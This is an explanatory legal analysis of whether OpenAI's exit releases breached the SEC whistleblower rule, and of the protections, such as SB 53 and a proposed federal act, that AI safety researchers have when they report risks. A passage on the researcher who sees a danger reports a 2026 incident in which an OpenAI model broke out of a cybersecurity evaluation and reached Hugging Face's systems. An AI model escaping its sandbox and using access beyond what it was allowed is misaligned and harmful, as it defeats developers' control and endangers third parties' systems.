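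Kohn relied on the SEC's case against J.P. Morgan Securities, which paid $18 million in January 2024. For more than three years, the firm had asked certain clients to sign confidential releases if they received a credit or settlement of more than $1,000, and over 300 signed. Aderton and colleagues write that the SEC read the terms as prohibiting clients from reporting concerns on their own initiative.

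J.P. Morgan's secrecy terms went much further than paragraph 10. Its clients had to keep the settlement, the facts behind it and everything else about the account confidential, including any possible wrongdoing. Paragraph 10 covers only the terms of the release and the amount paid. Those terms are evidence of a securities violation only if some other part of the release broke the rule, so the allegation about paragraph 10 cannot succeed on its own. J.P. Morgan is also a registered broker-dealer and investment adviser, and its penalty is a poor guide to what OpenAI might pay.

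### The waiver of money

The savings clause does not help OpenAI against the claim that it made employees waive whistleblower awards, because the SEC objects to such waivers even in contracts that allow reporting. Congress considered the minimum award "a critical component" of the programme because of the risk whistleblowers take.

From 2011, the insurer Health Net made departing employees explicitly waive the right to apply for an SEC award. In June 2013 it deleted that term and added a statement that nothing in the release would "impede the employee from communicating directly" with any government regulator. But it kept a general waiver of monetary recovery, limited "to the maximum extent permitted by law". According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Health Net, Inc* (2016), both versions violated the rule. Health Net paid $340,000. BlueLinx, whose 2013 agreements also combined a permission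 with a waiver, paid $265,000.

The SEC took the same position against the seven companies in September 2024. Lin and colleagues note that those companies' agreements explicitly allowed people to file charges with government agencies. One of the seven, Acadia Healthcare, had employees give up any share in an award while confirming that they could still take part in investigations.

These cases would settle the matter if OpenAI's waiver were the same as theirs, but its wording is different.

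| Contract | What the employee gave up |
|---|---|
| BlueLinx, from 2013 | "any monetary recovery in connection with any such complaint or charge" that she filed with an agency |
| Health Net, from 2013 | individual recovery "in any proceeding brought based on any communication by Employee" to an agency |
| Acadia | a share in "any monetary award resulting from the prosecution of such charge or investigation" |
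| OpenAI, paragraph 5 | "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency or other third party pursues claims "on Employee's behalf" |
| OpenAI, paragraph 20 | any further recovery "from OpenAI" for taking part in an agency's investigation or proceeding |

At BlueLinx, Health Net and Acadia, the waiver applied to money that resulted from the employee's report. Paragraph 5 of OpenAI's release applies when somebody pursues a claim for the employee, as the EEOC does when it seeks back pay for a worker who has suffered discrimination. The SEC brings a case to enforce the law, not on a whistleblower's behalf, and may then pay her for the information. Paragraph 20 comes closer to covering a whistleblower award because it applies to money for taking part in any investigation, but it covers only money "from OpenAI", and the SEC pays whistleblower awards.

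So OpenAI has a good argument that it never asked anyone to waive an SEC award. The likely origin of the wording supports this, because paragraph 5 looks like standard employment-law text that nobody had adapted to the SEC rule. The two agencies it names are the EEOC and the NLRB. After the Health Net case, the law firm Goodwin (2016) pointed out that the SEC's position on waivers of recovery differed from that of these agencies, neither of which has a comparable award programme.

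The whistleblowers can answer that most people don't read contracts this way. A former employee who sees that she may talk to agencies but waives "any monetary or other recovery" could reasonably assume that the waiver covers a whistleblower award. If the SEC judges the clause by the impression it leaves, that may be enough to break the rule. But the SEC would have to extend its precedents, and its many penalties for award waivers don't make this one any clearer.

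### How much the settlements prove

All of these cases ended in settlements, so, like the KBR order, they are better evidence of the SEC's view than of a court's. A company that can end an investigation for $265,000 has little reason to spend more on a trial, even if it thinks it would win. OpenAI could therefore make arguments to a judge that the settlements never tested, for example that an "action to impede" requires a purpose of impeding, and that a company which copies a standard form has none. The SEC has not required proof of such a purpose. In the September 2024 cases, as in KBR's, it also did not require proof that a clause had deterred anyone, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep*.

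The SEC has objected to consent requirements since 2015 and to award waivers since 2016. Even Hester Peirce, a commissioner who wanted to keep the rule narrow, agreed that Brink's had broken it. Peirce (2022), in *A Caution on the Limits of Authority*, objected to part of the remedy, a clause protecting reports to every federal, state and local agency. She argued that the SEC had no authority to impose so broad a requirement and that other companies did not have to copy the wording. OpenAI's release could therefore lack the model language in these settlements without breaking the rule.

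On the SEC's own reading, the release probably did break the rule, mainly because of paragraph 12. A court could go either way. The public text supports the four allegations in this order, from strongest to weakest:

1. **Consent before disclosure.** Paragraph 12 contains the requirement almost as Kohn described it, and the BlueLinx case suggests that a permission elsewhere may not cure it. An exception in the unpublished confidentiality agreement would weaken the allegation considerably.
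2. **Nondisparagement without an SEC exception.** Paragraph 14 does not mention the SEC, so Kohn's description is accurate. Whether the omission is unlawful is less certain, because "protected rights" and paragraph 5 both give OpenAI an answer.
3. **Secrecy of the terms.** The duty is in paragraph 10, but it is narrower than J.P. Morgan's, and the allegation needs another violation to depend on.
4. **Waiver of whistleblower awards.** The SEC's precedents are strongest here, but the leaked wording fits them worst. If the whistleblowers' exhibits include a waiver like BlueLinx's, this allegation would move to the top.

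## What protection a safety researcher has when going to government

Even if all four of Kohn's allegations are right, Rule 21F-17(a) covers only reports to the SEC about possible securities violations. Kohn presented the rule as a way to keep information about dangerous AI flowing to the government, but the "Right to Warn" signatories had already complained that many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that a researcher who sees a grave risk should be able to warn the government safely without first finding a statute it violates.

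If OpenAI told investors that it tested every model thoroughly, then skipping a test would be a safety problem and possibly a securities violation. But if OpenAI warned investors that a model might be dangerous and then released it, the investors would have little to complain about. Whether the SEC rule helps a researcher therefore depends on what the company told investors, however dangerous the model is.

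### Void clauses and dismissal

Someone who reports her employer runs two risks. The company may enforce her contract, by suing her or withholding her equity, and it may fire her. A law that voids a contract clause removes only the first risk. Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can fire them for any reason no law forbids.

The SEC can fine a company whose contracts break Rule 21F-17(a), but it cannot give anyone their job back. SEC officials acknowledged this in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 cases over attempts to impede whistleblower reports and only five over retaliation.

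An employee fired in retaliation for whistleblowing can sue under the Dodd-Frank Act for reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs. The Supreme Court limited this right in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). A real estate company had fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC. The Court held unanimously that he could not sue under Dodd-Frank, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC. The SEC's rules now also require the report to be in writing and to come before the retaliation.

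The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron fraud, protects people who report only to a supervisor, but Somers had missed its 180-day deadline. The act mainly covers companies that have registered securities with the SEC or must file reports with it, and OpenAI was not one of them when the whistleblowers complained. Once a company lists its shares, its staff are covered. The Supreme Court has extended the act to employees of a listed company's private contractors (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2026). OpenAI does business with listed companies, but applying that ruling to a researcher who says OpenAI misled its own investors would be a stretch.

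California law fills part of the gap. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees, including those at private companies, who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a supervisor. Someone in Somers's position at OpenAI's San Francisco office could use it, but only if she suspected a violation of law.

A researcher who gives documents to the government may also be disclosing trade secrets. A federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), protects people from liability under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". An employer that leaves notice of this immunity out of its confidentiality agreements cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from the employee in a trade secret case under the federal act. The immunity does not cover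 disclosure to a journalist or an outside evaluator. As worded, it also does not protect someone who gives a secret to an official merely because the technology is dangerous.

### Contracts that deter without binding

GAO interviewed officials at four agencies and specialists from six organisations that advise whistleblowers or employers. Most of the specialists said that broad or unclear NDAs discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees may not know the agreements can't be enforced. Some added that the cost of a legal battle could deter people even if they would win.

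GAO reported the opinion of a small group of specialists whom it chose for their experience, and did not measure how many reports NDAs had prevented. Sayidali and colleagues cite this opinion as a finding that NDAs "chill reporting". The opinion is still plausible, and it fits the caution that some former OpenAI staff showed even after the company had released them.

Few agencies can penalize a company for the wording of a contract alone, as the SEC does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, takes complaints about companies that deceive consumers, and it has declared that contracts which impede its investigations are unenforceable. But GAO lists the SEC as the only one of the four agencies that takes direct action against such contracts. The FTC also cannot protect people from retaliation for coming to it. A researcher who thinks OpenAI has misled its users about safety is therefore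 less protected than one who thinks it has misled its shareholders.

### California's SB 53

California was the first state to pass a law written for researchers like these, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power, including OpenAI.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They do not mention contractors. An engineer on an ordinary product who notices something alarming may not qualify either, though she keeps her rights under section 1102.5.

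A covered employee may report to:

- the California attorney general;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over her;
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The researcher needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A chatbot that encouraged 60 people to harm themselves, one at a time over a year, would probably not count.

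The second is that the developer has violated SB 53 itself. Sayidali and colleagues leave this out when they write that the law protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer that ignores its own safety policy may therefore be breaking the law now, even if it might not have been in 2024. A researcher who reports this does not have to show that 50 people could have died.

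SB 53 also prohibits a developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports, and from punishing her for making them. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

### The federal bill

In May 2025 Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, as a co-sponsor. Kohn said in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) that the bill "answers the call" for protection in the AI industry. His support suggests that he too thinks the SEC rule is not enough.

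The bill would protect disclosures about AI-related violations of federal law and about a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger standard comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have applied it for decades without requiring a catastrophe. A researcher would need only a reasonable belief that the violation or danger existed. She could report it to a regulator, the attorney general, a member of Congress or a supervisor with authority to act. If the company retaliated, she could seek reinstatement and double back pay.

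Gitau and colleagues support the bill but find several weaknesses in it. The most serious is that the bill protects a report about a danger only if the company failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. The phrase may be meant to stop employees from going to the government over a problem the company has already fixed. But the bill does not define an appropriate response, and a company could point to almost any response, even a cosmetic one. The researcher would then have to prove both that the danger was real and that the company had handled it badly, often without access to the people who handled it.

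The bill would make an NDA unenforceable against someone who has made a protected disclosure, but it would not forbid companies to write such NDAs. Gitau and colleagues want to add a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17. If GAO's specialists are right, the ban would help most of the people whom silencing clauses deter, because they never make a disclosure.

Sayidali and colleagues also note that the text does not clearly treat taking back equity as retaliation, although this was the threat Kokotajlo faced. They propose adding a sentence that says retaliation includes taking back equity and excluding someone from tender offers.

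The bill has made little progress. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, listed no action since the Senate referred the bill to committee on the day it was introduced. That month Grassley and Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing it with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. As of early December, it is unclear whether the final law will include the amendment. If Congress passes neither the amendment nor the original bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have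 to reintroduce the proposal.

A third proposal is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte's office published the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft with a section against retaliation.

### A researcher who thinks investors were misled

Suppose an OpenAI researcher learns that the company told investors an outside team had tested a model for dangerous capabilities. She knows the team never finished the tests, so she writes to the SEC.

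Her legal position is fairly good. Rule 21F-17(a) bars OpenAI from using her contract to stop her from reporting to the SEC, even if the contract requires the company's consent. Because she reported in writing before any retaliation, she can sue under Dodd-Frank if OpenAI fires her for it. The trade secret immunity covers the relevant documents if she sends them in confidence, and she may receive an award if the case leads to large enough penalties. She does not have to be right, but she must reasonably believe that a violation is possible.

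If a safety researcher tells only her manager, she loses the Dodd-Frank claim and has to rely mainly on California law. An anonymous tip to the SEC makes retaliation less likely, but if OpenAI fires her anyway, she will find it hard to prove that the company knew about the tip. SEC officials also told GAO that pursuing a retaliation case may reveal the whistleblower's identity.

### A researcher who sees a danger but no violation

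Suppose OpenAI has misled nobody, but the researcher believes a model could escape its test environment and attack other companies' computers, and her managers have decided to accept the risk. Sayidali and colleagues use a similar example, based on a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They consider it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand.

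The SEC rule, Dodd-Frank and the trade secret immunity would not help her, but SB 53 might. Under that law, she can go to the California attorney general or a federal authority if her job is to manage such risks and she reasonably believes that an escape could cause more than $1 billion in damage. An escape that she expects to cause $50 million in damage falls below the threshold.

It would then help her to look for a violation. OpenAI's published safety framework may require a safeguard that her managers skipped, and failing to follow the framework could break SB 53. If it did, section 1102.5 and the trade secret immunity would apply. This is an odd way to decide who may warn the government, since the danger is the same whether or not the company promised a safeguard. Under Grassley's bill she could report the danger itself, though her protection could depend on whether OpenAI had responded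 appropriately. New York already protects some reports of danger without a violation, but most states do not.

### A researcher who speaks to an outside evaluator

AI companies increasingly let outside organisations test their models, so a researcher with a safety concern may find it most natural to tell an evaluator, who may understand the problem better than any official. None of the laws above clearly protects that conversation, because an evaluator is not the SEC, the attorney general or a supervisor.

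On 1 October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied firing them for raising safety concerns.

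The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had been "outside the mandates of our jobs". Korbak had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang still had access to an executive's email because the IT department had failed to remove it. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.

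In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by supporters of AI whistleblowers, Koch (2026) also includes Balesni's claim that he was told OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research organisation Redwood Research. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of wrongdoing, because careful people use them routinely, but they make it harder for the researchers to show what they wrote.

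OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is more accurate. Some of the dispute should be easy to check. For example, IT records would show when Wang asked for her access to be removed and how soon she reported the email.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October and called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to fire people who shared safety information. OpenAI had until 13 November to answer. It is unclear whether the company did.

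On these facts, the three would find it hard to establish in court that they were whistleblowers, though the word may be fair in ordinary speech. Neither side has said that they went to a government agency, and their letter does not accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. They would have a better claim if OpenAI had dismissed them for raising a catastrophic risk with their managers. SB 53 protects such warnings, whether or not the employees also talked to METR. OpenAI says it dismissed them over the handling of information, so they would have to show that the internal warning contributed to the decision.

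Grassley's bill would do little to protect an employee who confides in an outside evaluator. Gitau and colleagues propose extending it to outside evaluators, but the extension would cover evaluators who report OpenAI to the government, not their sources. Their proposal on public disclosure comes closer to protecting such an employee. It would cover someone who went public after official channels had failed or because the danger was imminent.

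### Before signing or disclosing

A researcher's protection depends most on who receives her report. The same memo can be a protected disclosure if she sends it to the SEC, but can get her dismissed if she sends it to a friend at an evaluator. Someone with both a securities concern and a safety concern may need to make two reports. OpenAI's raising-concerns policy does not make an evaluator an outside authority.

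She should also be selective about which material she uses, because a short account with the few documents that support it is easier to defend than a copy of a whole shared drive. None of these laws permits her to open files she has no right to see. Messages to or from the company's lawyers need particular care, because the SEC rule has an exception for some of them. GAO's specialists warned that employers can often monitor staff communications, so writing a complaint on a work laptop is risky.

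A lawyer can tell a researcher which laws apply before she decides what to do. The trade secret immunity lets her show her lawyer confidential documents to report a suspected violation. Anyone who wants to report to the SEC anonymously and still claim an award must act through a lawyer. Legal advice is just as useful before signing exit papers, which may waive claims for past retaliation. AIWI, which published the analysis by Gitau and colleagues, helps people at AI companies find legal support, often for free. This section is general information, not legal advice, and small differences in a person's job, location or contract can change which protections apply.
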